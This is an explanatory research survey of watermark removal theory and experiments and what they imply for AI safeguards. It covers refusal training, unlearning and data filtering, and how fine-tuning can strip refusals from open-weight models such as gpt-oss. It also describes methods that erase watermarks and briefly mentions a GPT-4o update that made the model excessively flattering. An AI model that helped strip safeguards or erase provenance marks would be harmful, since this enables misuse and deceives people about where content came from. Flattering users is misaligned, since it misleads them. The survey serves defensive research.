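# What watermark removal research implies for safeguards that must survive adversarial editing

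## What is a watermark, what is a built-in safeguard, and when is either removed?

A digital watermark is a hidden signal in a picture, a text or a machine-learning model that the right test can detect. Generative AI companies add watermarks to their systems' output mostly so that people can find out where a picture or passage came from. A built-in safeguard is a property of an AI model itself that limits the harm people can do with it. The most familiar example is refusal. Developers train a model to turn down requests for, say, help with a biological weapon.

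Watermarks and built-in safeguards serve different purposes, but both are meant to survive changes that their makers can neither see nor forbid. Anyone who receives a watermarked picture can edit it, and anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. Research on digital watermarking goes back to the 1990s and now includes theorems about removal. Most of what researchers know about removing safeguards comes from experiments of the last few years, so it is useful to ask how much of the watermarking research also applies to safeguards.

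### Watermarks and their detectors

A watermarking scheme needs an embedder that adds a signal and a detector that tests for it. Google uses neural networks for both in SynthID-Image, the scheme it applies to its AI-generated pictures. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that takes a finished picture and returns a nearly identical one, and a decoder that takes any picture and returns a score. Training improves the decoder's ability to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones while keeping the visible change under a fixed limit. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

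Many schemes also use a secret key, a random number that determines which of many possible patterns counts as the mark. The operator needs the key to run the detector, and an attacker who lacks it has to edit without knowing which pattern to remove.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of unmarked items it flags, and its true positive rate is the share of marked items it flags. Operators choose the score at which the detector flags an item. A setting that catches more marked items also tends to flag more unmarked ones, so a true positive rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Gowal and colleagues set every system they compare to a false positive rate of 0.1%, or one unmarked picture in a thousand. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) use the example of professors screening student essays to explain why the rate has to be low.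 At a rate of 5%, a thousand honest essays would yield about fifty false accusations.

Watermarks also differ in where they are applied. SynthID-Image changes the picture after the model has made it, and most text schemes bias the model's choice of words as it writes. Both mark the output without changing the model. Other schemes alter the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine what the model does. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods of this kind. One trains a model to imitate a watermarked model until its own text carries the mark. Another adds a little random noise to chosen weights and later tests text for traces of that noise.

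### A text detector worked by hand

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scheme that changes the scores before the draw. It feeds the previous token into a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. The bonus makes the model more likely to choose a green token when many continuations would do, but it changes almost nothing when only one will, as with "Obama" after "Barack" in the paper's example.

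The detector does not need the language model. It regenerates the green list for each position, counts the green tokens and asks how surprising the count would be in text whose writer knew nothing of the lists. With T tokens, a green share γ of the vocabulary and G green tokens found, the test score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a 200-token passage will contain 50 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. A watermarked passage with 90 green tokens has a z-score of 40/6.1, or about 6.5, which would almost never happen by chance. If someone edits the passage until only 60 green tokens remain, z falls to 1.63, just under the cutoff of 1.645 that Zhang and colleagues use, which gives a 5% false positive rate.

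A higher cutoff protects innocent writers from being flagged but makes the watermark easier to remove. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text only when z exceeds 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. At that cutoff, the text in this example needs at least 75 green tokens to be flagged, so an attacker has to remove 16 rather than 30.

In the same example, a secret key makes the watermark harder to remove. Suppose the operator mixes the key into the random number generator, so that the attacker cannot tell green tokens from red. A replacement token is then green a quarter of the time, and each swap also redraws the green list for the next token. The chance of green therefore drops from 45% (90 in 200) to 25% at two positions, an average loss of 0.4 green tokens per swap. Getting from 90 green tokens down to 60 takes about 75 well-spaced swaps, over a third of the passage.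 An attacker with the key could look for neighbouring green tokens and turn both red with one well-chosen swap, so 15 swaps might be enough.

The detector works well on unedited text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 99.4% of about 500 passages, each about 200 tokens long, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, a moderate bonus and a cutoff of 4. The misses were mainly passages that left the model little choice of words, such as text it had memorised. The formula is only an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that it produces more false positives than the theory predicts. The paper offers an exact test based on the binomial distribution, but this test is strictly valid only if the scheme colours each token independently.

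### Three kinds of built-in safeguard

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text (pre-training), then adjust its behaviour with further training on a smaller, selected dataset (fine-tuning). They can add safeguards at either stage.

Refusal training belongs to the later stage. Developers show the model unsafe requests and reward it for declining them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a model it released for download in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) then rewarded the model for complying, which brought refusals close to zero while the model kept its general abilities. Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer it.

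Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as a model that no longer shows any knowledge or behaviour found in a chosen set of examples and performs as before on everything unrelated. A simple method runs training in reverse on those examples, making the model worse at predicting them. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal activity caused by harmful text and preserves the activity caused by harmless text. It is hard to tell from the outside whether such methods erase knowledge or only block access to it. One check is to train the model on the topic again and see how quickly the ability returns, since a fast return suggests that the knowledge was still there. Barez and colleagues also point out that a model may rebuild a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge it has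 kept, which no check on the erased examples would reveal.

Data filtering acts before the model has learned anything. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removes pre-training documents containing biology that weapon-makers could use. A keyword list flags suspicious documents, and in the fuller version a small classifier then decides which of them to drop. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training did. The stricter version, which uses keywords alone, removed about 8% of the pre-training documents, many of them presumably harmless. A model trained on the remaining documents has no knowledge of the subject to unlock, so an attacker has to teach it. However, the filtered models could still answer questions in the forbidden area when the prompt supplied the relevant text.

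### What is left once the weights are public

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can also screen prompts and answers with separate filters, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and withdraw a version that turns out badly. These protections are lost with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a user can trivially disable a filter shipped alongside the weights. They also note that when a 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version, but that it cannot do the same with gpt-oss, released that year, because the copies are on other people's machines.

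Watermarks that bias the choice of words have the same weakness. As Gloaguen and colleagues point out, someone who has downloaded a model can skip the biasing step and sample tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities. The filter and the bias are both software around the model, and only properties of the weights are in every copy. This is why people who release open-weight models are interested in watermarks in the weights and in built-in safeguards.

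Tampering can alter those properties. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as modifying a model's weights or its internal representations, the patterns of activity that arise while it processes text, so clever prompts do not count. Researchers have studied fine-tuning more than any other form of tampering, and many people can now do it with methods that use little compute because they train only a small add-on to the weights.

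### Removal as a game

Whether an attack has removed a watermark or safeguard depends on how removal is defined, and papers that reach different conclusions about whether a defence works often use different definitions. A definition needs to state what the attacker starts with, which changes the attacker may make, how much quality may be lost, and what counts as success.

Zhang and colleagues give a precise version for output marks. The attacker receives a prompt x and a marked response y, and produces a new response y′. A function Q grades any response to the prompt between 0 and 1. The attack succeeds if

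Detect(x, y′) = 0 and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y),

that is, if the detector finds nothing and the new response is at least as good as the old one. Without the condition on quality the game would be trivial, since a blank page carries no watermark. The new response does not have to mean the same as the old. A student who wants an unmarked essay will be content with a different essay that earns the same grade.

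The definition of safeguard removal needs a quality condition for a similar reason. Hossain and colleagues found that, without a limit on lost ability, some attacks produce models that comply with every harmful request but are too damaged to help much with any of them. They therefore allow a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so a model that scored 50% must still score at least 45%.

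The table lists the four parts for an image watermark in Gowal and colleagues' setting, a text watermark under Zhang and colleagues' definition of the attack, a watermark in weights under Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, and refusal as Hossain and colleagues measure it.

| Target | Attacker starts with | Changes allowed | Quality limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image mark | A marked picture and, at most, limited use of the detector | Any edit, including having another AI model redraw the picture | The picture still serves the attacker's purpose; some visible flaws may be acceptable | The detector misses the mark at its fixed false positive rate |
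| Text mark | A prompt, a marked response and use of the model, but no key | Any rewriting, even one that changes the meaning | The response is as good an answer as before | The detector finds no mark |
| Mark in weights | All the weights, but no key | Fine-tuning, merging with another model, storing weights less precisely, deleting some of them | No fixed figure; the model should remain useful | The detector finds no mark in the altered model's text |
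| Refusal | All the weights and internal activity | Any fine-tuning or change to internal activity | At most a 10% relative drop on MMLU-Pro | The model complies with more harmful requests |

An attacker can check whether a model's refusals are gone by asking it a forbidden question and reading the reply, but often cannot be sure a watermark is gone without access to the detector. This difference affects how hard each is to remove.

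### Strong and weak protection, deliberate and accidental loss

Watermarks can also be classed as strong or weak by the edits they must withstand. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it, using any edits, without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark has to withstand only a stated set of edits, such as changes to a limited number of words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under assumptions they consider realistic, but they still see uses for weak ones, such as keeping AI-generated text out of training data or making it harder to cheat on an assignment.

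Safeguards have a similar pair of terms. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines strong resistance as a model's staying below a set level of harmfulness however long an attacker trains it, and weak resistance as its staying below that level for at least a given number of training steps. Weak resistance aims to make an attack require more resources than the attacker has. A weak watermark assumes a limit on how far the output may change, while weak resistance assumes a limit on the attacker's resources, so a guarantee about one does not translate directly into a guarantee about the other. Weak resistance is the realistic aim for safeguards. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, found that existing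 defences often fail against attacks unlike those they were built to stop.

Watermarks and safeguards are often removed by accident. Cropping or compressing a picture can remove its watermark, and a website may do either automatically. People who download a model may shrink it to fit their hardware, merge it with other models or fine-tune it on their own business records, and any of these changes can erase a watermark in the weights. Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so Hossain and colleagues list accidental tampering as a separate category.

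Gowal and colleagues distinguish robustness to everyday changes from security against malicious ones. They measure robustness by the average result over many ordinary edits, and security by the worst case. A mark that survives 99 of 100 common edits scores well on average, but anyone who finds the hundredth can remove it. Tests with ordinary edits can therefore show that a mark or safeguard fails even without a deliberate attack. To learn whether it would survive deliberate removal, researchers have to let an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence, choose the edit.

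## Can an output watermark survive an attacker who must only match its quality?

An attacker can remove a watermark from a text without knowing where it is. The main theoretical result, by Zhang and colleagues, is that random changes will eventually remove the watermark if the attacker discards any change that makes the text worse. The attacker in their theorem has a prompt and one watermarked response, but not the key. The attacker also doesn't know which watermarking scheme the operator uses, and may have only models much weaker than the one that wrote the response.

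The theorem holds if the attacker can judge quality, can make random changes that preserve quality often enough, and can reach a wide range of other good responses by repeating such changes. Most of the later disagreement is about whether real attackers meet these conditions.

### What the attacker needs

Zhang and colleagues give the attacker a quality oracle, a black box that assigns a grade Q(x, y) to any response y to a prompt x. The grade can't depend on who or what wrote the response, so human answers are graded on the same scale. The oracle only has to be reliable up to the quality of the model's own responses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the watermarked model itself could be the oracle, because checking work is usually easier than producing it.

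The attacker also has a perturbation oracle P, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a randomly altered response. For text, P could blank out a few words and have a small unmarked model fill the gap. The condition on P is that

Pr[Q(x, P(x, y)) ≥ Q(x, y)] ≥ p

for every prompt x and response y, where p is a fixed number above zero. In words, at least a share p of the proposed changes leave the response no worse than before. This share doesn't have to be large. If only one change in ten is acceptable, the attacker makes about ten proposals for each one kept.

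The last condition concerns where repeated changes can lead. We can represent each response of at least a given quality as a point, with an arrow from one point to another wherever P can turn the first response into the second in a single step. An attacker who keeps making acceptable changes takes a random walk along these arrows. The theorem requires that the walk can get from any point to any other (irreducibility) and that it isn't locked into cycles of a fixed length (aperiodicity). A standard result is that the probability of being at each point then approaches a fixed value as the walk continues, wherever it started. These fixed values make up the stationary distribution, and the walk has mixed once its probabilities are close to them.

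Some prompts, such as a set of equations whose solution must appear in a fixed format, have only one good answer. The attack fails on these prompts because any change lowers the answer's quality, but the operator can't watermark the answer either. Watermarking requires many good responses to choose from, and Zhang and colleagues expect that the attack will usually be possible when a prompt allows that many.

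### The proof

The attacker follows a short procedure.

1. Grade the marked response and call the grade q₀.
2. Ask the perturbation oracle for a random change to the current text.
3. Grade the result. Keep it if the grade is at least q₀, and otherwise go back to the text before the change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times and output the text that remains.

Every comparison is with the original grade, not the previous version's, so small losses can't add up as long as the judge is accurate.

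The next part of the proof uses the detector's false positive rate, f, to show that good unmarked responses exist. Zhang and colleagues define this rate over the choice of key, so for any fixed response, the detector flags it with probability at most f when the key is drawn at random. If f is 1%, the detector flags at most ten of a thousand good essays, averaged over all possible keys, so on average at least 990 carry no mark. The operator can't solve this by marking a larger share of the good essays, because the detector would then falsely flag more honest writers' work.

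The walk is likely to end at one of these unmarked responses. Once it has mixed, the probability of each final text depends only on the quality grades and the perturbation oracle, and the operator drew the key independently of both. The final text is therefore nearly independent of the key, so the detector flags it about as rarely as it flags text written without the model. If d is the walk's remaining distance from its stationary distribution, the watermark is gone with probability at least (1 − f)(1 − d).

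The full theorem has two more factors. The attacker succeeds with probability at least

(1 − v/100)(1 − f)(1 − d)(1 − b).

The term b is the chance that the judge rejects so many proposals that the walk is too short, and the attacker can reduce b by making more proposals. The number v depends on how much the theorem assumes about mixing. In the simpler version v is 50, so the walk has to mix only when the marked response is of at least median quality, and the guarantee covers only those responses. With a false positive rate of 10%, this gives a success probability of about 45%. If the walk also mixes from lower-quality starting points, v can approach zero and the success probability approaches 1 − f. No attacker without the key can do better than that, since even unmarked text is sometimes flagged.

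### How long the walk takes

Whether the attack is practical depends on the number of steps needed for mixing. A table of all the probabilities of moving from one response to another has a set of characteristic numbers, its eigenvalues. The largest is 1. If g is the size of the second largest, then the number of accepted changes needed to come within d of the stationary distribution is at most about

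(1 / (1 − g)) × log(1 / (π × d)),

up to a constant factor, where π is the stationary probability of the least likely response.

Suppose there are 10¹⁰⁰ good responses, all equally likely in the stationary distribution, and d is 1%. The logarithm is then about 235. If g is 0.99, the bound is about 23,500 accepted changes. If g is 0.9999, it is about 2.35 million. The number of good responses matters little because the bound depends only on its logarithm, but a g very close to 1 can make the attack impractically slow. g is close to 1 when the good responses form clusters with few paths between them.

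Nobody has computed g for real text, because the table would need a row for every good response. The theorem rules out strong watermarks only where mixing is reasonably fast, and nothing in its proof suggests that mixing is that fast for any particular kind of text.

### Equal quality without equal meaning

The theorem would not hold in general if the attacker also had to preserve the meaning of the response. Suppose the prompt asks for a story and leaves the characters' names to the model. An operator could hide a mark in the choice of names. An attacker who only wants a good story can remove the mark by renaming the characters, but one who had to keep the names could not. If the prompt had specified the names, the operator could not have hidden a mark in them.

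This definition fits a propagandist who can use any convincing picture of an event, but it fits less well when the attacker wants to pass off one particular text, such as a legal argument whose details matter. The theorem also doesn't cover weak watermarks.

Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why better models might make watermarks weaker. Suppose a prompt has N good responses. The attacker picks a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any text into an effectively random number between 1 and 2²⁵⁶, and adds to the prompt the condition that the response's hash must be below 2²⁵⁶/N. Each response meets the condition with probability 1/N, so on average only one does. A model that follows the prompt then can't embed a watermark by choosing among good responses. The attacker won't know N in advance but could find it by trying different values.

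The experiment requires a model that can write to such a condition, because finding the response by trial and error would take about N attempts, which is infeasible for an essay. Zhang and colleagues present the idea only as intuition, and they noted in November 2023 that models at the time couldn't evaluate even simple hash functions. Milder conditions would have a similar but smaller effect, since every condition that halves the number of acceptable responses leaves the operator less room for a watermark.

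They argue more broadly that progress in AI will help attackers more than defenders, because more capable models are better at judging and editing outputs. They acknowledge that they have no proof of this.

### The tests on Llama-2-7B

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on text from Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model released by Meta in 2023. The model received the first 20 tokens of a news article and continued it, usually for 200 tokens. At each step of the attack, a smaller model, T5-XL, replaced a span of about six words. A reward model, trained to predict human preferences, then graded the new text, and GPT-3.5 checked it for basic errors. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared the final text with the original.

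They attacked three schemes: the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, Unigram, and EXP. Unigram is a variant of the green-list scheme that uses a single green list for the whole text, which makes it more resistant to small edits. EXP uses the key to steer the random draw of each token without changing the model's word probabilities on average.

| Scheme | Average detection score before | Average detection score after | GPT-4's comparison, from −1 (original strongly preferred) to +1 |
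|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

The judge was essential to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues had T5-XL write 40 continuations on its own, GPT-4 strongly preferred the Llama text every time, so a weak editor with a decent judge had produced text it couldn't have written alone. A version of the attack that redrew small squares of a picture also weakened two image watermarks, again with a slight loss of quality.

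These results show that the attack can work but not how often, because the averages cover only texts on which it succeeded. In the tests, the attack could stop as soon as the detection score fell below 1.645, which is one reason the green-list average is just under that number. An attacker without the key can't calculate the score, and so can't use it to decide when to stop. For that case, Zhang and colleagues suggest continuing until about 70% of the words in a 500-word text are new.

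### A test of the assumptions

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether real attackers have the abilities the theorem assumes. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than Llama-2-7B, to write 270 watermarked stories, essays and news articles under three schemes: green-list, SIR and Adaptive. SIR and Adaptive use the meaning of the preceding text to choose which tokens to favour, to make the mark more likely to survive paraphrasing. The researchers then edited the texts in seven ways, including swapping single words (1,000 steps), paraphrasing one sentence at a time (150 steps) and rewriting the whole document (100 steps).

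The researchers couldn't measure mixing directly, so they looked for traces of the starting point. They took two responses to the same prompt, edited one, and asked a language model which of the two the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model would have been right only by chance. Each of the 4,555 tests covered about ten snapshots from a single walk. To pass, the model had to name the right origin for every snapshot, whichever order the two candidates appeared in. Llama-3.1-70B passed all but 53 tests. GPT-4o solved 49 of those, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a model trained to reason at length, solved the last four. In a harder trial with 500 paraphrased sentences and very similar starting texts, all 54 origins were found.

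The clues could be quite small. After 108 paraphrased sentences, GPT-4o failed to identify which of two originals an essay on space exploration came from. The essay still mentioned NASA's plan to return to the Moon by 2024, which appeared in only one of them.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested the judges by checking how well various models predicted people's verdicts on 795 edited texts, each compared with its original. The best was a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 77%. It was too expensive for attacks with hundreds of steps, so they used a smaller reward model that scored 70%. People disagreed with about a third of that model's approvals. In an attack with many steps, such errors create many chances for a bad edit to be accepted.

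On average, the attacks removed the mark from 26% of texts. Ten volunteers compared samples of the successful results with the originals and judged about 40% to be at least as good. Adjusting for this lowers the average success rate to 10%.

### How much do the low removal rates show?

The averages of 26% and 10% give equal weight to all seven editing methods, including several that hardly ever worked, but an attacker would choose a good one. After human review, the best method for each scheme succeeded in 18%, 23% and 49% of cases. Each figure comes from at most 20 reviewed texts, and picking the best of seven methods after the fact somewhat overstates an attacker's success. Even so, a competent attacker would probably do better than 10%.

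The number of marks counted as removed also depends on the cutoff. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a mark as removed only if the score fell below the average for unmarked text plus two standard deviations, a false positive rate of about 2.3%. For one scheme (their tables disagree on whether it is the green-list scheme or SIR), marked texts began with an average score of 5.32 and had to fall to 1.27. All seven methods brought the average below 3.4, so a detector with the cutoff of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend would have missed a text with the average edited score, whichever method was used. An operator who wants almost no false accusations would therefore have caught far fewer of these texts than one would expect from the 26% figure.

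The study also favours the attacker because the Adaptive scheme, which was the hardest to remove, had already damaged some of its texts. Text marked with this scheme averaged 16 grammatical errors, against fewer than four in unmarked text from the same model, largely because a few examples were badly garbled. An attacker can more easily match the quality of a damaged text.

### Which assumptions fail?

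Experiments can't refute the proof, but they can show that its conditions don't hold for a given attacker. The tests mostly support the condition on the perturbation oracle. The automatic judge accepted between 36% and 82% of proposed changes, depending on the editing method, and the theorem requires only some fixed share above zero. The judge was too lenient, so the true shares are lower, but nothing suggests they are close to zero.

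The assumption of a quality oracle is less realistic. The theorem requires an exact judge, and none of the models tested was close to one. The results also suggest that a more capable model is not automatically a better judge. Without extra training, GPT-4-Turbo reached an F1 score of 68% at best, against 71% for Llama-3.1-70B, and some reward models near the top of a public ranking did much worse than both. Training on human verdicts helped more than general capability did. All these judges date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may be better.

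A person can also do the judging. A student can read two versions of a paragraph and keep the better one, or let the software run and repair the result at the end. Zhang and colleagues imagine a student who has a week before a deadline and pays hundreds of dollars for GPT-4 to do the judging. If cheap judges are unreliable, removal takes such attackers more money or effort but remains possible.

The evidence on mixing is harder to interpret because the origin tests show that none of the walks had mixed when they stopped, but not whether longer walks would have. Running time was a constraint for some methods, since one of the document rewriters needed 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps. Sentence paraphrasing took less than a second per step, so an attacker could run many more than the 150 steps tested.

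Some walks might also never mix. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a story prompt that both *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would answer well. An attacker turning one into the other by small changes would have to pass through muddled mixtures of the two, which a strict judge would reject. The good responses may therefore form separate groups that small changes can't connect, and irreducibility would fail. Larger changes could move between groups, but they are also more likely to damage the text, as the document rewriters' low acceptance rates show. An attacker could instead tolerate a temporary drop in quality, which the procedure in the theorem doesn't allow.

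Several of the editing methods made this outcome likely. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve a sentence's meaning, so an essay about the Moon stays about the Moon after any number of steps. Such a walk could change the wording thoroughly and still fail the origin test.

### Is full mixing necessary?

Full mixing guarantees that the mark is gone, but an attacker just needs to get the detector's score below the cutoff, and that score reflects only one aspect of the text. In the results of Harel-Canada and colleagues, for example, the mark had disappeared from about a quarter of the edited texts, even though models could trace every one of them to its origin.

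A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. In the earlier example, a 200-token passage has 90 green tokens, where chance alone would give 50. Suppose the attacker repeatedly replaces the token at a random position, and every replacement is acceptable. Replacing all 200 tokens at least once takes about 1,180 steps on average, because many steps hit positions that have already changed. Until then, some of the original wording remains and the walk hasn't mixed.

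The mark fades much faster. It survives at a position only if both the token there and the one before it are untouched. After t steps, a fraction 0.99ᵗ of positions still meet this condition, and the expected number of green tokens is 50 + 40 × 0.99ᵗ. That number drops to 74, just too few for a cutoff of 4, after about 51 steps. Real edits have to fit their context and some will fail, so actual attacks need more proposals. But the gap between 51 and 1,180 steps is why a text can lose its mark and remain easy to recognise.

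In one such example from Zhang and colleagues, 15 accepted changes lowered the watermark score of a watermarked article about the American football player Hakeem Butler from 7.34 to 2.78. The article was still plainly about Butler at the same event, and many of its sentences were intact.

In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a theorem about computer code. Tools called obfuscators rename variables, insert code that does nothing and rewrite expressions without changing what a program does. If quality means that the program works, these changes preserve it by design, so the attacker needs no judge. The changes divide all working programs into separate groups, and a walk can never leave the group it starts in. The researchers proved that the walk mixes within its group, provided that every change can be undone and the group is finite.

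They also assume that the detector's scores are distributed the same way within each group as among unmarked programs in general. If so, the detector flags the final program no more often than ordinary code, even though the walk has covered only a small part of the possible programs. The islands that threaten the original theorem therefore don't affect this result.

The assumption is plausible for schemes like the green list, which depend on short runs of tokens, and the researchers tested it. They took 1,620 marked Python programs with an average score of 5.9 and ran 30 separate walks of 100 changes from each. For 96% of the programs, a statistical test found no significant difference between the resulting scores and those expected of unmarked code. This is what one would expect if the assumption always held, since such a test gives a false positive in about 5% of cases. But with only 30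 walks per program, the test could have missed a faint remaining signal.

Ordinary obfuscators had the same effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues applied four of them to code from two models under three watermarking schemes, including the text version of Google's SynthID. They measured how often the detector ranks marked code above unmarked code, where 50% is chance. Before the attack, all three schemes had settings that reached over 90%. After it, more than 99% of the results lay between 40% and 60%. The programs still worked, but many obfuscated programs are nearly unreadable. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to run the code, but a student who handed in unreadable code would arouse suspicion.

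The argument is weaker for marks tied to meaning. If a scheme hides its signal in the choice of topics, arguments or names, edits that preserve those choices also preserve the signal. The attacker would have to change the content, and the walk could then slow or stop if good responses form isolated groups. *Disappearing Ink* itself proposes marks based on what code does as a possible defence. SIR and Adaptive are only partly tied to meaning, because they use the meaning of earlier text to decide which tokens to favour but still place the mark in the tokens. It is an open question how far a mark can depend on meaning and still survive an attacker who is free to change that meaning.

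An attacker can also avoid random walks by averaging the word probabilities of several models while generating text. Each model's watermark uses a different key, so the marks largely cancel out. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a random walk on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral 3-8B, all newer than Llama-2-7B. Averaging three models was enough to bring detection scores below 2. The random walk could weaken detection, but it lowered quality and was much slower than averaging. The averaging attacker never edits a marked text, but does need access to several models and their word probabilities.

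## What can be guaranteed when the attacker's edits are limited?

The impossibility theorem rules out only strong watermarks. A weak watermark can come with a guarantee if the attacker may change the marked version only by a limited amount. The value of such a guarantee depends on whether the limit measures changes in a way that matches what people see or read.

### The information-hiding game

The oldest guarantees come from information theory. *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (Moulin and O'Sullivan, 2003) analyses a game in which one side hides a message in a picture or recording, an attacker alters the result, and a decoder with a secret key tries to read the message. The hider and the attacker each have a limit on how much distortion they may add. The hiding capacity is the largest number of message bits per sample (such as a pixel value) that the decoder can reliably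 recover against the best attack within the attacker's limit.

Cohen and Lapidoth's *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, partly presented in 2000, derives the capacity for samples drawn independently from a normal distribution. Distortion is the average squared change per sample. Suppose the samples have a variance of 100 and the hider may add a distortion of 1. If the attacker's limit is also 1, the capacity is about half a bit per sample. If the attacker's limit is 10, the capacity falls to about 0.06 bits per sample, which is still 60,000 bits in a million samples. In general, with variance σ² and a hider's limit of D₁, the capacity is positive as long as the attacker's limit is below (σ + √D₁)². In this example that threshold is 121, and an attacker allowed that much distortion could replace every sample with zero.

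The attacker in this game knows everything about the system except the key, and the decoder doesn't know which attack to expect. But the limit has to hold every time. Cohen and Lapidoth showed that the capacity falls to zero if the attacker only has to meet the limit on average. Moulin and Wang (2004) explain in *Capacity and Random-Coding Exponents for Channel Coding with Side Information* that this happens because the attacker can erase the whole signal with some fixed probability and otherwise leave it alone. In the example, an attacker with an average limit of 10 could blank about one recording in twelve. The other eleven messages would get through, but capacity in this theory requires an error rate that shrinks towards zero. Moulin and O'Sullivan avoided the problem by assuming an attacker who alters each sample separately, which keeps the total distortion close to its average.

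### Marks that look random without the key

A high-capacity mark can still be easy to notice. An error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can recover it after errors, and that structure could give the mark away. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, introduced codes that avoid this. Nobody with realistic computing power can tell their codewords from random bits without the key. Someone with the key can still recognise a codeword after a fixed fraction of its bits has changed, however long the codeword is.

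A generative model uses random numbers to choose its output, and the watermark replaces them with a codeword. In the simplest case, the text is a string of bits, and the model draws each bit so that it tends to match the corresponding bit of the codeword. The detector treats the text as a damaged copy of the codeword. Because each response gets a fresh codeword, no efficient test can tell marked responses from unmarked ones, so the mark can't lower any quality score that a computer can feasibly calculate.

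The key is a list of small sets of positions, called parity checks. Every codeword has an even number of 1s in each set, apart from some random errors that the encoder adds to hide the pattern. If an attacker flips a share p of the bits at random, a check on three positions still holds with probability

(1 + (1 − 2p)³) / 2,

ignoring the encoder's own errors. When p is 20%, this is 60.8%. Out of 10,000 checks, about 6,080 will hold, against 5,000 (give or take 50) in an unmarked text. When p is 40%, only about 5,040 will hold, which is too close to chance. A much longer text with a million checks would make the mark visible again, with 504,000 checks holding against 500,000 (give or take 500). When p is 50%, each check holds exactly half the time and no length of text is enough.

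Small sets make the mark more robust, but an attacker can find them more easily. A 16,384-bit codeword has about 730 billion possible sets of three bits, few enough for a computer to try them all. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker could recover the key this way from the most robust version of an image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song. Larger sets take longer to find, but errors weaken their signal more.

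Christ and Gunn's text watermark survives random substitutions at any rate below one half. It also survives random deletions if the text has few repeated words. But real attackers choose their edits. Christ and colleagues built a code that survives a constant rate of chosen insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if the attacker has the detection key and unlimited computing power. An operator could therefore publish the key and let anyone check for the mark. The claim that the mark is undetectable without the key depends on a new conjecture that noisy codewords of certain codes look random once their positions and symbols have been secretly shuffled.

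This guarantee may cover only a very small rate of edits. The rate grows roughly with the seventh power of the bits of real choice the model has per token, so halving those bits cuts the rate by a factor of about 128. Christ and colleagues estimate that realistic text has only about one bit per word.

### Why half the bits is the limit

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that no scheme with a low false positive rate can reliably withstand attackers who may change slightly more than half the bits. For codes with an alphabet of q symbols, the limit is a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols.

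In the proof, the attacker ignores the marked string and writes a new one, drawing every symbol at random. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/q, so the attacker changes about 1 − 1/q of the symbols. As in the random-walk proof, the new string is independent of the key, so a detector with a low false positive rate will almost always miss it. A mark that could withstand this many changes would have to be detected in the new string, so no mark with a low false positive rate can withstand them. Even if the operator accepts a false positive rate of 50%, the detector misses about half of these strings.

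For bits, q is 2 and the limit is 50%. For bytes, q is 256 and the limit is 255/256, or about 99.6%. The same attack reaches both limits, since replacing every byte with a random one changes about 99.6% of the bytes and half of the bits, so the higher figure doesn't mean the defender is better protected. The limit applies to the worst attack of a given size, not every attack. For example, inverting every bit changes all of them, but a detector could invert them back.

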